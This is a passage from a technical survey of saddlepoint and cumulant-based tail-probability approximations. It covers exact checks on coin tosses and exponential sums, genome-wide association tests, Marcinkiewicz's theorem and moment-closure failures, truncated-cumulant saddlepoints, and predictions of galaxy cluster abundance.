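The formula can be checked against exact coin-toss probabilities. For at least 60 heads in 100 tosses, exp(t) = 1.5, w = 2.007 and the corrected u is 1.633. The corrected formula gives 0.02846, and the exact probability is 0.02844. Without the correction, the estimate is 0.0227, about 20% too low. For at least 80 heads, the corrected formula gives 5.60×10⁻¹⁰, and the exact probability is 5.58×10⁻¹⁰.

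Sun and colleagues use the same correction in coding theory. In their codes, a sender keeps transmitting until the receiver signals that it has decoded the message. Choosing when the receiver should try to decode requires the probability that a sum of random contributions, one for each transmitted symbol, is still below a threshold. For a channel that flips each bit with a fixed probability, this sum is a rescaled binomial variable, so they can compute its distribution exactly. They plot the exact curve between two saddlepoint curves, which correspond to the smallest and largest amounts by which the sum can overshoot the threshold. For a channel with normally distributed noise, their estimates closely match a million simulations. They publish only plots of these comparisons, without error figures, so readers can learn little from them about relative accuracy far into the tail.

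Luo, Kuipers and Beerenwinkel (2026), in *Numerical approximations of population size distributions for multi-type branching processes*, estimate how many cells of each type a growing tumour contains. They move the threshold by half a step and use u = 2 sinh(t/2)√K″(t), another form of the lattice correction. They have no closed formula for K, so they compute it and its derivatives by solving differential equations numerically. In models with five cell types, their results closely match a million simulated histories, while a normal approximation has much larger errors in almost every case. The simulations are a good check for common outcomes, but a million histories are too few to check probabilities of one in a million.

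### When there is no saddlepoint

Tilting by a positive t requires a finite MGF at t, which rules out Student's t-distribution. If X is positive and its density falls like exp(−√x), the MGF is finite only for t ≤ 0. Saddlepoints then exist for thresholds below the mean, but not for those above it.

Even when the MGF is finite for some positive t, some thresholds may not have a saddlepoint. Lugannani and Rice describe a family that includes the density proportional to exp(−x)/(1 + x)⁴ for x > 0, which has a mean of about 0.27. Its MGF is finite only for t ≤ 1. At t = 1, the tilted density is proportional to 1/(1 + x)⁴ and has a mean of 1/2, the largest that tilting can reach. For a sum of n such variables, no threshold above n/2 has a saddlepoint.

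Tilting works poorly for heavy-tailed sums because it changes every term in the same way, while such sums usually become very large through a single extreme term.

Saddlepoints can also fail to exist for a joint distribution. Luo and colleagues prove that every combination of positive cell counts has a saddlepoint if each cell type is present at the start or enters from outside. In their example with three cell types, some combinations have no saddlepoint because this condition fails. Their solver reports when it cannot find a saddlepoint, and they provide a second method for many of these cases.

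### Genetic studies with few cases

Genome-wide association studies provide a large practical test of these approximations. They compare people who have a disease (cases) with people who do not (controls), and test millions of genetic variants for a link with the disease. Because they run so many tests, researchers usually count a link as significant only if its p-value is below 5×10⁻⁸. The p-value is the tail probability of a test statistic if the variant has no effect.

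Dey, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *A Fast and Accurate Algorithm to Test for Binary Phenotypes*, use the statistic

S = Σ Gᵢ(Yᵢ − μᵢ).

Yᵢ is 1 if person i has the disease and 0 otherwise, μᵢ is that person's predicted risk from factors such as age and sex, and Gᵢ is the number of copies of the variant, adjusted for the same factors. If the variant has no effect, each Yᵢ is a biased coin toss with known probability μᵢ. The whole CGF then has a simple formula:

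K(t) = Σ ln(1 − μᵢ + μᵢ exp(Gᵢt)) − t Σ Gᵢμᵢ.

With few cases, S is very skewed, and the traditional test, which treats S as normal, goes wrong in the tail. Dey and colleagues instead use a variant of the Lugannani–Rice formula by Barndorff-Nielsen,

P(X > x) ≈ Q(w + ln(u/w)/w),

which always gives a value between 0 and 1. On the test case it gives 7.13×10⁻⁶ above 30, also within 0.2% of the exact value.

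They simulated a billion variants with no effect for each of three studies of 20,000 people. At the 5×10⁻⁸ level, a correct test should produce about 50 false positives per billion. The false-positive rates in the two unbalanced studies were:

| Cases : controls | Normal-based test | Saddlepoint test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 : 18,000 | 1.63×10⁻⁶ | 4.9×10⁻⁸ |
| 40 : 19,960 | 1.33×10⁻³ | 3.5×10⁻⁸ |

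The normal-based rates are about 32 and 26,600 times the intended level. In a study of 10 million variants with 40 cases, the normal-based test would produce around 13,000 false positives. The saddlepoint test produced about 49 and 35 false positives per billion. The expected count is 50, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the first count is consistent with the intended level and the second suggests that the test is slightly conservative.

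The saddlepoint test also did well on real data from 18,267 patients in Michigan. Dey and colleagues tested 13 million variants for links with four diseases, including cystic fibrosis, which had only 28 cases. The normal-based test gave many associations that were probably spurious. The saddlepoint test gave seven, all found in earlier studies. One, with a p-value of 3×10⁻¹⁵, was a variant near *CFTR*, the gene known to cause cystic fibrosis.

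The main alternative, Firth's test, had similar statistical power but was far slower. Dey and colleagues estimate that testing 10 million variants against 1,500 diseases, with 2,000 cases and 18,000 controls for each, would take 117 years of processor time with Firth's test and 1.09 years with the saddlepoint test. The saddlepoint test saves time partly by calculating the exact CGF only for people who carry the variant and treating everyone else's contribution as normal. It also uses the normal approximation whenever S is within two standard deviations of its mean. The p-values in that range can be inaccurate when cases are very scarce, but they are far from significant.

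*Efficiently controlling for case-control imbalance and sample relatedness* (Zhou, Nielsen and colleagues, 2018) extends the test to studies that include relatives, in a program called SAIGE. The model gives each person a random effect that is correlated between relatives. Once the program has estimated these effects, it treats the outcomes as independent, so the CGF is again a simple sum. This sum only approximates the true CGF, because the program estimates the probabilities from the same data.

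Large health databases usually have few cases per control. *Scalable and Robust Regression Methods for Phenome-Wide Association Analysis* reports that 1,431 of 1,688 yes-or-no traits in UK Biobank have fewer than one case per hundred controls. Researchers have since run SAIGE 4,045 times on data from US veterans, producing more than 350 billion tests of a variant against a trait, according to *Accelerating Genome- and Phenome-Wide Association Studies using GPUs*.

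## What happens when the untracked cumulants are set to zero

A saddlepoint approximation needs the whole function K(t), but the tracked cumulants supply only the first few coefficients of its power series. The simplest solution is to truncate the series by setting every untracked cumulant to zero, which makes K(t) a polynomial. In the late 1930s, Józef Marcinkiewicz proved that a polynomial of degree three or more is never the CGF of a distribution. Physicists, chemists and engineers have still truncated cumulants for decades, sometimes with good results but sometimes with absurd ones, such as negative energies.

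### Marcinkiewicz's theorem

*Generalization of a Theorem of Marcinkiewicz* (Miller, 1967) states the theorem in terms of MGFs. If P(t) is a polynomial with P(0) = 0, then exp(P(t)) is an MGF if and only if P(t) = a₁t + a₂t², with a₁ real and a₂ ≥ 0. P(t) is then the CGF of a normal distribution, or of a constant if a₂ = 0. Any other distribution whose cumulants are all finite therefore has infinitely many non-zero cumulants.

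That conclusion needs one more step, because cumulants give only the derivatives of K at t = 0. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, warns that two characteristic functions can agree near 0 and differ elsewhere. That cannot happen here, because when only finitely many cumulants are non-zero, the moments are those given by the power series of exp(P(t)), which converges for every t. The MGF is therefore finite everywhere and equal to exp(P(t)), so the theorem applies.

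The proof compares the MGF at a complex number u + iv with its value at u. The absolute value of exp((u + iv)X) is exp(uX), and the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values, so |M(u + iv)| ≤ M(u). If M = exp(P), the real part of P(u + iv) therefore cannot exceed P(u).

Suppose P has degree m and leading term ctᵐ, which dominates far from the origin. At the point with distance r and angle θ, the real part of P(u + iv) is then about crᵐcos(mθ), while P(u) is about crᵐcosᵐ(θ). If c is positive and m ≥ 3, take θ = 2π/m. The real part is then about crᵐ, and P(u) is smaller because cos(2π/m) lies strictly between −1 and 1. This contradicts the requirement that the real part never exceed P(u). If c is negative, θ = π/m gives the same contradiction. If m = 2 and c is positive, there is no contradiction, because cos(2θ) = 2cos²(θ) − 1 never exceeds cos²(θ).

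*Some Extensions of a Theorem of Marcinkiewicz* (Lukacs, 1958) gives an elementary proof along these lines and extends the result. For example, adding a polynomial of degree three or more to the CGF of a difference of two independent Poisson variables never produces a CGF, so one cannot change only the third cumulant of such a variable.

*Stability in the Marcinkiewicz Theorem* (Eremenko and Fryntov, 2021) starts from Ostrovskii's generalisation of the theorem, under which a distribution is normal if its MGF is finite everywhere, has no zeros in the complex plane and does not grow too fast. Any non-normal distribution fails at least one of these conditions. The sum of ten exponentials has an MGF that is infinite from t = 1 on. A coin toss with values ±1 has the MGF (exp(t) + exp(−t))/2, which is zero at t = iπ/2. A Poisson variable's MGF has no zeros but grows like the exponential of an exponential.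 Eremenko and Fryntov add that, under the same limit on growth, a distribution is nearly normal if its MGF has no zeros in a wide strip.

### Inverting a truncated CGF

One can see what goes wrong by trying to recover a density from a truncated CGF. For a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1, the inversion formula is

p(x) = (1/2π) ∫ exp(K(iv) − ivx) dv, over all real v.

Keep only the third cumulant, so that K(t) = t²/2 + κ₃t³/6 with κ₃ > 0. The integral converges, and completing the cube gives

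p(x) = a × exp(x/κ₃ + 1/(3κ₃²)) × Ai(a(x + 1/(2κ₃))), with a = (2/κ₃)^(1/3).

Ai is the Airy function, which decays smoothly to the right and oscillates around zero to the left. With the test case's skewness of 0.632, p(x) is negative from x = −3.58 to x = −2.38 and keeps changing sign farther to the left. Its lowest value is about −0.015, at x = −2.8, where the normal density is 0.008.

A positive κ₄ does more damage. With κ₃ = 0, the truncated characteristic function is

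exp(K(iv)) = exp(−v²/2 + κ₄v⁴/24).

A characteristic function is an average of numbers with absolute value 1, so its absolute value can't exceed 1. The function truncated after the fourth cumulant exceeds 1 once v² is above 12/κ₄ and then grows without limit, so the inversion integral diverges. Including the skewness doesn't prevent this, because it changes only the phase. In the test case, the truncated function has absolute value 1 at v = 4.5, where the true one has absolute value 1/243. Three cumulants give a curve that is partly negative, but adding the correct fourth gives no curve because the integral diverges. The integral converges again with six cumulants and diverges again with eight.

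When κ₄ is negative, the integral converges, but the result is not a probability density because it is negative in places. Amoretti and Brattan (2026), in *Staying positive*, study random noise in models of fluids, where theorists often stop at the fourth cumulant. With a variance of 1 and κ₄ = −1.2, their curve is negative for |x| between about 3.0 and 4.5, with a minimum of about −0.0043.

Yet plenty of distributions have this variance and fourth cumulant. Amoretti and Brattan construct one by adding a small normal variable to a coin toss with values ±0.88. The uniform distribution, scaled to variance 1, is another. The four numbers are fine, and the trouble comes from the zeros after them. Amoretti and Brattan show that a symmetric distribution with variance 1 must satisfy

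κ₆ ≥ κ₄² − 9κ₄ − 6.

For κ₄ = −1.2, this makes κ₆ at least 6.24 (it is 6.86 for the uniform distribution). Setting κ₆ to zero therefore gives a set of cumulants that no distribution can have, whatever values the later cumulants take.

Some short lists of cumulants belong to no distribution, whatever values the later cumulants take. The excess kurtosis must be at least the squared skewness minus 2, and every list of four cumulants that meets this condition belongs to some distribution. Amoretti and Brattan apply the condition to a published model of a Brownian particle, in which the noise over a time step has variance 2Tδt and fourth cumulant −24ε₁δt, where T is the temperature, δt is the length of the step and ε₁ is a positive constant. The excess kurtosis is therefore −6ε₁/(T²δt). When δt is less than 3ε₁/T², this is below −2, so no noise distribution has these cumulants.

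### Closing a system of equations

Most people who truncate cumulants do so to solve moment equations rather than to invert a CGF. In a nonlinear random system, the equation for each moment usually involves higher moments, so no finite set of equations is complete. Cumulant-neglect closure sets all cumulants above some order to zero, so the higher moments can be written in terms of the lower ones.

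In a simple example, a particle at position X feels a restoring force −X³ and random kicks, so that dX = −X³dt + √2dW, where W is Brownian motion. In the steady state, the average mₙ of each power Xⁿ is constant. This gives m₄ = 1, m₆ = 3m₂, m₈ = 5 and so on, but no equation for the variance m₂ itself. Setting κ₄ = m₄ − 3m₂² to zero gives m₂ = 0.577, compared with the exact value of 0.676.

| Cumulant set to zero | Positive solutions for m₂ | Error of the best one |
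|---|---|---|
| κ₄ | 0.577 | −15% |
| κ₆ | 0.632 | −6% |
| κ₈ | 0.648 and 0.337 | −4% |
| κ₁₀ | 0.654 and 0.488 | −3% |

The estimates improve slowly as the order increases, even though no distribution has the cumulants they assume. From the eighth order on, a false second solution also appears. It can be detected here because every distribution satisfies m₄² ≤ m₂m₆, which in this case becomes 3m₂² ≥ 1. The false solution's values of m₂, 0.337 and 0.488, both violate this inequality.

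An early and famous failure came from the quasi-normal theory of turbulence, which keeps the third cumulants of the velocity but sets the fourth to zero. Ogura (1963), in *A consequence of the zero-fourth-cumulant approximation in the decay of isotropic turbulence*, solved the resulting equations numerically at four Reynolds numbers, which measure how strong inertia is relative to viscosity. At 28.8 and 14.4, the energy spectrum became negative after about 2.8 and 4.2 units of time, respectively. This is impossible because the energy at each length scale is an average of squares. At 7.2 and 1.8, Ogura saw no negative energy, but viscosity largely controlled the flow there, so the nonlinear terms hardly mattered. At 1.8, a calculation without any inertia gave adequate results. Mamaloukas and Mazumdar (2014) report a later explanation, that the failure came from assuming the third moments were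 exactly zero at the start.

In random vibration, engineers use the same closure to predict how structures respond to irregular forces. *Continuation method on cumulant neglect equations* calls it useful and popular but finds that it introduces "several nonphysical artifacts". In *Responses of dynamic systems excited by non-gaussian pulse processes*, Hu applied a fourth-order closure to a nonlinear oscillator under random pulses and got reasonably accurate second moments but inaccurate fourth moments. This is a bad sign for tail probabilities, since the higher moments depend more on the tails.

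The most systematic tests come from chemistry, where Schnoerr, Sanguinetti and Grima (2014) ask in *Validity conditions for moment closure approximations in stochastic chemical kinetics* when closure gives physically possible answers. They require means and even central moments to stay positive, and the moments to settle to the same values from every starting point, as the true moments do. In one of their systems, a cell makes a protein in random bursts, and pairs of protein molecules then combine and are no longer counted. The equation for the mean involves the variance, whose equation involves the third moment. When bursts average 20 molecules and the third cumulant is set to zero, the equations have an acceptable steady state only if production is fast enough. At lower rates, the solutions diverge, although the real system reaches a steady state at every rate.

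Their other examples include the Schlögl system, whose deterministic equations have two stable states, and the Brusselator, whose deterministic equations oscillate forever. In both, the true averages settle to a single value.

| Highest cumulant kept | Protein: smallest valid mean number | Schlögl: valid volumes | Brusselator: valid volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 3.3–147 | 1.4–22 |
| 3 | 31 | 2.1–346 | 0.41–89 |
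| 4 | 61 | 2.8–530 | 0.57–320 |
| 5 | 75 | 5.6–707 | 0.79–4,900 |

Above the upper limits, closure gives the Schlögl system two different long-run averages and makes the Brusselator's average oscillate forever. Keeping more cumulants raises these limits, but for the protein it narrows the range in which closure works, while making the mean more accurate within that range. Schnoerr and colleagues could not trace the false states and oscillations to any sudden growth in the neglected cumulants. They recommend comparing each closure with those of higher order.

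### The case for truncating anyway

In *A remark on truncation schemes of cumulant hierarchies* (1980), Hänggi and Talkner point out that truncation can conflict with Marcinkiewicz's theorem. If a closure keeps a non-zero cumulant above the second and drops all later ones, no non-negative probability density can have the resulting cumulants. They conclude that nobody can justify the neglect in advance, but they do not call truncation an "empty concept", and they cite a nonlinear model in which the first cumulants converged numerically as the order of truncation rose. They expect poor convergence for a system equally likely to be in either of two separate states. For example, the second, fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants of a coin toss with values ±1 are 1, −2, 16 and −272, so each one dropped is larger in magnitude than the last one kept.

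The theorem rules out a truncated list of cumulants only as a model, meaning a complete description of some random quantity. The list can still be used as the start of an expansion, which need not be positive everywhere as long as the omitted terms are small where one uses it. For example, the sum of the first four terms of the series for exp(−x), 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6, is negative for x above 1.6, although exp(−x) never is, but it is still a good approximation at x = 0.1.

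The same reasoning applies to averages. The average of a polynomial of degree four depends only on the first four cumulants, so setting the others to zero does not change it. The average of a smooth function f of a nearly normal quantity is a series in which higher cumulants multiply further coefficients of f. Setting those cumulants to zero assumes only that their contribution is smaller than the acceptable error, not that they are actually zero. The size of the error does not depend on whether any distribution has the resulting set of cumulants.

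Cumulant propagation sets the untracked cumulants to zero. To estimate the average output of random networks of width n with a mean squared error of about n^(−K), Wu and colleagues track cumulants up to order K. They prove that the method reaches this error when the activation functions are polynomials. The proof does not require that a distribution exist with the tracked cumulants and all others equal to zero.

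Truncation has also succeeded in physics. *Dimension reduction of noisy interacting systems* (2022) compares several ways of closing the equations for a very large population of interacting agents and finds that cumulant truncation does best. *Checking the validity of truncating the cumulant hierarchy description* (2013) agrees that truncation succeeds in the limit of infinitely many units but leaves open whether it is reliable for small systems. *Quantum and classical correlations in open quantum-spin lattices via truncated-cumulant trajectories* (2022) defends truncation even if it matches no physical state, because it embeds the problem in a larger family of problems, which is common practice in physics. The paper presents this as an assumption that results can refute. Su and Wang (2026), in *Unit-Circle Moment Closure*, reach roughly the same conclusion as the others, that the cumulant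 method is useful near a normal distribution but direct truncation can be inaccurate or unstable far from one.

### Moments that no distribution has

The Alignment Research Center goes further and suggests that good estimates might legitimately come from moments that no distribution has. Its argument concerns a model of all the activations in a neural network. If the model gives positive probability only to activations that some input produces, it corresponds to a distribution over inputs, and its estimate of a rare event is the exact probability under that distribution.

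Requiring an estimate to be exact for some distribution over inputs rules out some reasonable estimates. Suppose a function on N possible inputs has a 50% chance of being 0 everywhere and a 50% chance of being 1 at a single input, and that telling the two cases apart is computationally infeasible. A sensible estimate of how often the function equals 1 is 1/(2N). But an estimate that meets the requirement can be non-zero only if the function equals 1 somewhere. Since no feasible method can determine whether it does, the estimate generally has to be 0.

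The alternative is to give some probability to activations that no input produces. But a network might check its own activations for consistency, and a distribution of this kind would predict failures that never happen. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes to drop the distribution and keep only high-level properties such as moments. The moments may be inconsistent, as long as nobody knows of a specific inconsistency.

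That proviso separates the proposal from the failures of closure, because a negative variance and the false solution m₂ = 0.337 are both known inconsistencies. The Alignment Research Center gives the sum-of-squares algorithm as an example of what such a procedure might look like. The algorithm takes a list of proposed moments and requires the average of every squared polynomial up to some degree to be non-negative. For a single variable, the list always belongs to some distribution if these averages are strictly positive. With several variables, such as a network's thousands of activations, some lists pass the checks but belong to no distribution. The idea is so far a suggestion, and there are no estimates to test it on.

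### Reading off a tail probability

Truncation can be justified as an expansion only if the omitted terms are small compared with the answer. This is much harder to satisfy for a tail probability than for an average of ordinary size, because a tail probability is small. A tail probability is also the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and no low-degree polynomial follows that jump closely. In the test case, this justification holds reasonably well for the tail above 20 but fails for the tail above 30, where successive groups of Edgeworth terms kept growing.

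Nor does a truncated list have a tail probability of its own to approximate, since it has no distribution. Each method fills in the untracked cumulants differently, often without setting them to zero. The three-cumulant Gram–Charlier density, for example, has a sixth cumulant of −10κ₃², because its average of He₆, which is κ₆ + 10κ₃², is zero. The following estimates all start from the mean, variance and skewness of the sum of ten exponentials:

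| Method | Implied excess kurtosis | Implied sixth cumulant | Above 20 | Above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram–Charlier or Edgeworth | 0 | −4 | 3.3×10⁻³ | 3.5×10⁻⁹ |
| Airy-type curve | 0 | 0 | 3.7×10⁻³ | 6.0×10⁻⁷ |
| Cornish–Fisher | 0.52 | 0.67 | 5.1×10⁻³ | 5.6×10⁻⁶ |
| Two-point distribution | −1.6 | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact | 0.6 | 1.2 | 5.0×10⁻³ | 7.12×10⁻⁶ |

The Airy-type curve is the only one whose cumulants after the skewness are all exactly zero. It underestimates the probability of a value above 30 by a factor of 12. That is still much more accurate than the Gram–Charlier estimate, although both curves go negative in the lower tail.

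Requiring the approximation to be a genuine probability distribution does not by itself fix the tail estimate. The two-point distribution in the table has exactly the right mean, variance and skewness, but its larger value is only 14.3. A three-point distribution can match the first five cumulants and still never exceed 18.3. *Boolean Cumulants and Exact Reduced Descriptions of Renewal-Driven Systems* (2026) proposes a similar closure, which replaces a system's noise with noise that takes only N values. The resulting approximate densities are non-negative at every N, but they end at a finite distance, so any event beyond it is assigned a probability of zero.

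The Cornish–Fisher estimate is the best of the four because it assumes an exponential tail and S happens to have one. Someone who knew only the first three cumulants could not have checked this.

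## Saddlepoint approximations built from only a few cumulants

Someone who has only four cumulants can still use the saddlepoint method by replacing K(t) with the first four terms of its power series:

K₄(t) = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2 + κ₃t³/6 + κ₄t⁴/24.

By Marcinkiewicz's theorem, K₄ is not the CGF of any distribution unless κ₃ and κ₄ are both zero. The calculation barely changes. One solves the cubic equation K₄′(t) = x, computes w and u from K₄, and puts them into the Lugannani–Rice formula.

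Easton and Ronchetti (1986), in *General Saddlepoint Approximations with Applications to L Statistics*, proposed building saddlepoint approximations from a few cumulants when the cumulant generating function K has no usable formula. One of their examples is the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest observations before averaging. They found their approximations accurate when compared with exact results, even for very small samples. Gatto and Ronchetti (1996) applied the method to nonlinear statistics. They expanded the statistic to second order, approximated its first four cumulants from the expansion, and used these to estimate densities and tail probabilities.

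### The test case

For the sum of ten exponentials, K₄(t) = 10(t + t²/2 + t³/3 + t⁴/4), so the saddlepoint equation for the threshold 30 is

10(1 + t + t² + t³) = 30.

The truncated saddlepoint equation has the solution t = 0.811, whereas the full K gives t = 2/3. With w = 4.488 and u = 5.493, the estimate is 2.9×10⁻⁶. This is too low by a factor of 2.5, compared with about 160 for the Edgeworth estimate. For the threshold 20, the truncated saddlepoint estimate is 4.74×10⁻³, which is 5% too low.

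| Cumulants used | Saddlepoint above 20 | Saddlepoint above 30 | Edgeworth above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.70×10⁻³ | 6.0×10⁻⁷ | 3.5×10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 4.74×10⁻³ | 2.9×10⁻⁶ | 4.3×10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 5.01×10⁻³ | 4.9×10⁻⁶ | 3.2×10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | 5.06×10⁻³ | 6.1×10⁻⁶ | 1.5×10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | 5.04×10⁻³ | 7.0×10⁻⁶ | 9.2×10⁻⁶ |
| Full K | 5.00×10⁻³ | 7.13×10⁻⁶ | |
| Exact | 5.00×10⁻³ | 7.12×10⁻⁶ | 7.12×10⁻⁶ |

Almost all of the error comes from truncating the cumulant generating function K. With three cumulants, the saddlepoint estimates agree to two digits with those from the Airy-type curve, which inverts the same truncated K exactly.

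The saddlepoint method does better than Edgeworth because it keeps the cumulants inside an exponential. The normal density at 30 contains the factor exp(−z²/2) = exp(−20). The saddlepoint formula replaces the 20 with tx − K(t), which is 9.01 for the full K and 10.07 for K₄. An error of 1.06 in the exponent changes the probability by a factor of 2.9, and the rest of the formula reduces this to 2.5. The Edgeworth expansion leaves the exponent at 20, so its polynomial has to correct for a factor of about 60,000.

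An approximation can keep the cumulants in an exponent and still fail. The Edgeworth section's factor exp(κ₃z³/6) does, giving a "probability" of 48 at the threshold 30. That factor comes from expanding the exponent in powers of the threshold's distance from the mean. For the test case, the exact exponent is (x − 10) − 10 ln(x/10), whose power series around x = 10 converges only up to x = 20. The truncated saddlepoint method instead expands K in powers of t and then solves for t without further expansion. The series for K converges for t below 1, and the saddlepoint for 30 is at t = 2/3. The first four terms there add up to 10.37, compared with 10.99 for the full K.

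The true saddlepoint is 1 − 10/x, which is below 1 for every threshold x, so adding cumulants eventually gives the full Lugannani–Rice estimate. But as the threshold rises, the saddlepoint approaches 1 and convergence slows. At a threshold of 60, the four-cumulant estimate is 1.7×10⁻²⁰, too low by a factor of more than 16,000. Cornish–Fisher does better at both thresholds with the same four cumulants, though it happens to suit gamma distributions.

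### When there is no usable root

A real CGF has a positive second derivative everywhere, but K₄ may not. For a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1,

K₄″(t) = 1 + κ₃t + κ₄t²/2,

which is positive for every t only if κ₃² < 2κ₄ (or if κ₃ and κ₄ are both zero). The test case meets this condition, since κ₃² is 0.4 and 2κ₄ is 1.2. A negative excess kurtosis always violates it.

Consider the sum of ten variables, each uniform between −1 and 1. After standardising, its skewness is 0 and its excess kurtosis is −0.12, so the saddlepoint equation is

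t − 0.02t³ = z.

For z = 2.5 the equation has three roots, at about 3.09, 5 and −8.09. Only the first is usable, because K₄″ is negative at the other two. As t increases from 0, the left side rises to 2.72 at t = 4.08 and then falls. For any z above 2.72 the only root is negative, and K₄″ is negative there, so u is t times the square root of a negative number. The method therefore gives no estimate for sums above 4.97, although sums can be as large as 10 and about one in 380 exceeds 4.97.

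The estimate becomes inaccurate before it ceases to exist, and is 10% too high at z = 2.5 and 59% too high at z = 2.7. At z = 2.7, K₄″ is close to zero, which makes the term 1/u in the Lugannani–Rice formula too large. Adding the sixth cumulant makes the second derivative positive everywhere, but then every threshold has a saddlepoint, even those above 10, although the sum can never exceed 10.

### Damping the higher terms

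Wang (1992), in *General saddlepoint approximations in the bootstrap*, modified Easton and Ronchetti's method to prevent its "potential deficiencies". The usual form of this repair damps the third- and fourth-order terms as t grows. For a sum of n terms,

K_b(t) = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2 + (κ₃t³/6 + κ₄t⁴/24) × exp(−b²κ₂t²/(2n)).

One chooses b large enough to make the second derivative positive everywhere. For the ten uniform variables, any b above about 0.39 works. At z = 3.5, the undamped method has no usable root, but the damped method with b = 1/2 gives 8.2×10⁻⁵, which is 19% below the exact probability of 1.01×10⁻⁴. The normal approximation gives 2.3 times the exact probability.

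Damping discards correct information when the original K₄ was already usable. In the test case, b = 1/2 lowers the estimated probability of exceeding 30 from 2.9×10⁻⁶ to 2.3×10⁻⁶, a third of the true value. For very large t, the damped terms vanish and K_b becomes the CGF of a normal distribution, so the estimate returns to the normal approximation in the far tail.

### Replacing K with a simpler function

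Kolassa, in *Saddlepoint Approximations in the Case of Intractable Cumulant Generating Functions*, deals with a related problem, in which K is available but K′(t) = x is hard to solve. He replaces K with a simpler function L, solves L′(t) = x, and uses the resulting t in K. The tilted distribution's mean, K′(t), then misses the threshold by

N = (x − K′(t))/√K″(t)

standard deviations. Treating the tilted distribution as normal and allowing for the miss gives

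p(x) ≈ exp(K(t) − tx) × φ(N)/√K″(t),

P(X > x) ≈ exp(K(t) − tK′(t) + u²/2) × Q(u + N), with u = t√K″(t).

If L = K, then N = 0 and these formulas become Daniels's density formula and the tilted-normal tail formula. Otherwise, the skewness correction is generally not zero, and the density's relative error grows from order 1/n to order 1/√n. Kolassa's tail formula also has an error of order 1/√n. *On the approximation of saddlepoint expansions in statistics* also gives conditions under which an approximate saddlepoint is good enough, and applies them to the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is used to test for correlation between successive errors in a regression.

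Kolassa's main example is the logistic distribution, with K(t) = ln(πt/sin(πt)). He uses L(t) = −ln(1 − t²), the CGF of the two-sided exponential, which makes the saddlepoint (√(1 + x²) − 1)/x. For a single logistic variable and a threshold of 10, his tail formula gives 4.7×10⁻⁵, compared with the exact probability of 4.5×10⁻⁵. In his density plots, the Edgeworth series is the most accurate near the mean but "fails miserably" for large values, where the saddlepoint versions remain accurate.

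This L has the wrong variance, 2 instead of 3.29. When Kolassa rescaled L to correct the variance, the approximation became poor. K and the original L go to infinity in the same way at t = ±1, so their difference stays bounded, and rescaling destroys this match. A Taylor polynomial, by contrast, matches the cumulants exactly but stays finite at t = ±1. Kolassa's method is also of little use when only four cumulants are known, because it still requires K and its first two derivatives at the approximate saddlepoint.

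### Counting galaxy clusters

Cosmologists have used both a saddlepoint and an Edgeworth formula to predict the number of very massive galaxy clusters. In the standard Press–Schechter model, matter collapses into an object of mass M or more wherever the early universe's density, averaged over a region containing mass M, exceeded the mean by a critical amount. The number of clusters therefore depends on a tail probability. *Extracting cosmological information from galaxy spectra and observations of high-redshift objects* puts the rarest observable objects at 3 to 5 standard deviations above the mean.

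Many theories of the early universe predict slightly skewed density fluctuations. A parameter called f_NL measures the strength of the effect, and in the simplest model the skewness is proportional to it. Matarrese, Verde and Jimenez, in *The abundance of high-redshift objects as a probe of non-Gaussian initial conditions*, apply a saddlepoint approximation and keep only the first-order effect of skewness in the exponent. In standardised form, their result is

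P(X > z) ≈ (φ(z)/z) × exp(κ₃z³/6).

This is nearly the same as the skewness-corrected formula of Fang and colleagues, with φ(z)/z in place of Q(z). That replacement alone causes an error of 20% at the smaller of the scales Matarrese and colleagues consider and less than 5% at larger ones. They restrict the formula to z below 1/κ₃ because the expanded exponent has the wrong curvature beyond that point. For higher thresholds they integrate the truncated CGF numerically, which gives the tail of the Airy-type curve. In the test case, zκ₃ is 2 at a threshold of 20 and 4 at 30, so both are outside the formula's range.

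LoVerde and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Scale-Dependent Non-Gaussianity on Cosmological Structures*, instead use the Edgeworth formula with three cumulants, Q(z) + φ(z)κ₃He₂(z)/6. They trust it only while the terms in κ₃² change the predicted number of clusters by less than 5%. In one strongly skewed model, this allows masses up to 1.55×10¹⁵ h⁻¹ solar masses today (h ≈ 0.7), but only 2.25×10¹⁴ h⁻¹ solar masses at redshift 0.9, when clusters of a given mass were rarer. They also compared the Edgeworth and saddlepoint formulas with a numerical integral that assumes all cumulants after the third are zero. The Edgeworth formula was closer for a large positive skewness, and the saddlepoint formula for a small positive skewness and a large negative one.

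The difference between the formulas is usually small. According to a fit by LoVerde and Smith (2011), in *The Non-Gaussian Halo Mass Function with fNL, gNL and tauNL*, an f_NL of 100 produces a skewness of about 0.03 at 10¹⁵ solar masses. The increase in the tail probability over the normal case is then:

| z | Edgeworth formula | Saddlepoint formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 14% |
| 5 | 61% | 85% |

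Solving the saddlepoint equation for the truncated K, without expanding the exponent, gives 74% at z = 5, about halfway between the two.

In *Large-scale non-Gaussian mass function and halo bias* (2009), Grossi, Verde and colleagues tested both formulas on simulations of 960³ particles in a box about 5.4 billion light-years across. They ran one simulation with normal initial fluctuations and four with f_NL of ±100 and ±200. They then compared the number of dark matter halos, the clumps in which galaxies and clusters form, in each of the four runs with the number in the normal run. Both formulas fit well, but only after Grossi and colleagues multiplied the critical density by √0.75 to allow for non-spherical collapse. This has the same effect as dividing f_NL by about 1.5, so the uncorrected formulas exaggerated the effect of skewness by roughly half. For most halos, the collapse model therefore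 caused more error than the choice between the formulas.

The plots suggest that the Edgeworth formula is better at low masses and the saddlepoint formula at high masses, as theory predicts. Grossi and colleagues give no percentage errors for either formula, and the most massive halos are few, so their counts are very noisy. The test is also not fully independent, since Verde worked on both formulas and Matarrese on the saddlepoint one. However, the simulated counts agree with those of two other groups, including Pillepich, Porciani and Hahn (*Halo mass function and scale-dependent bias from N-body simulations*, 2008). Some earlier studies found that the formulas did not match simulations. Grossi and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement came from mixing two definitions of f_NL that differ by a factor of 1.3.

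LoVerde and Smith later found a version of the Edgeworth formula that works better for the most massive halos. They expand the logarithm of the tail probability instead of the density, which puts the cumulants back into an exponent:

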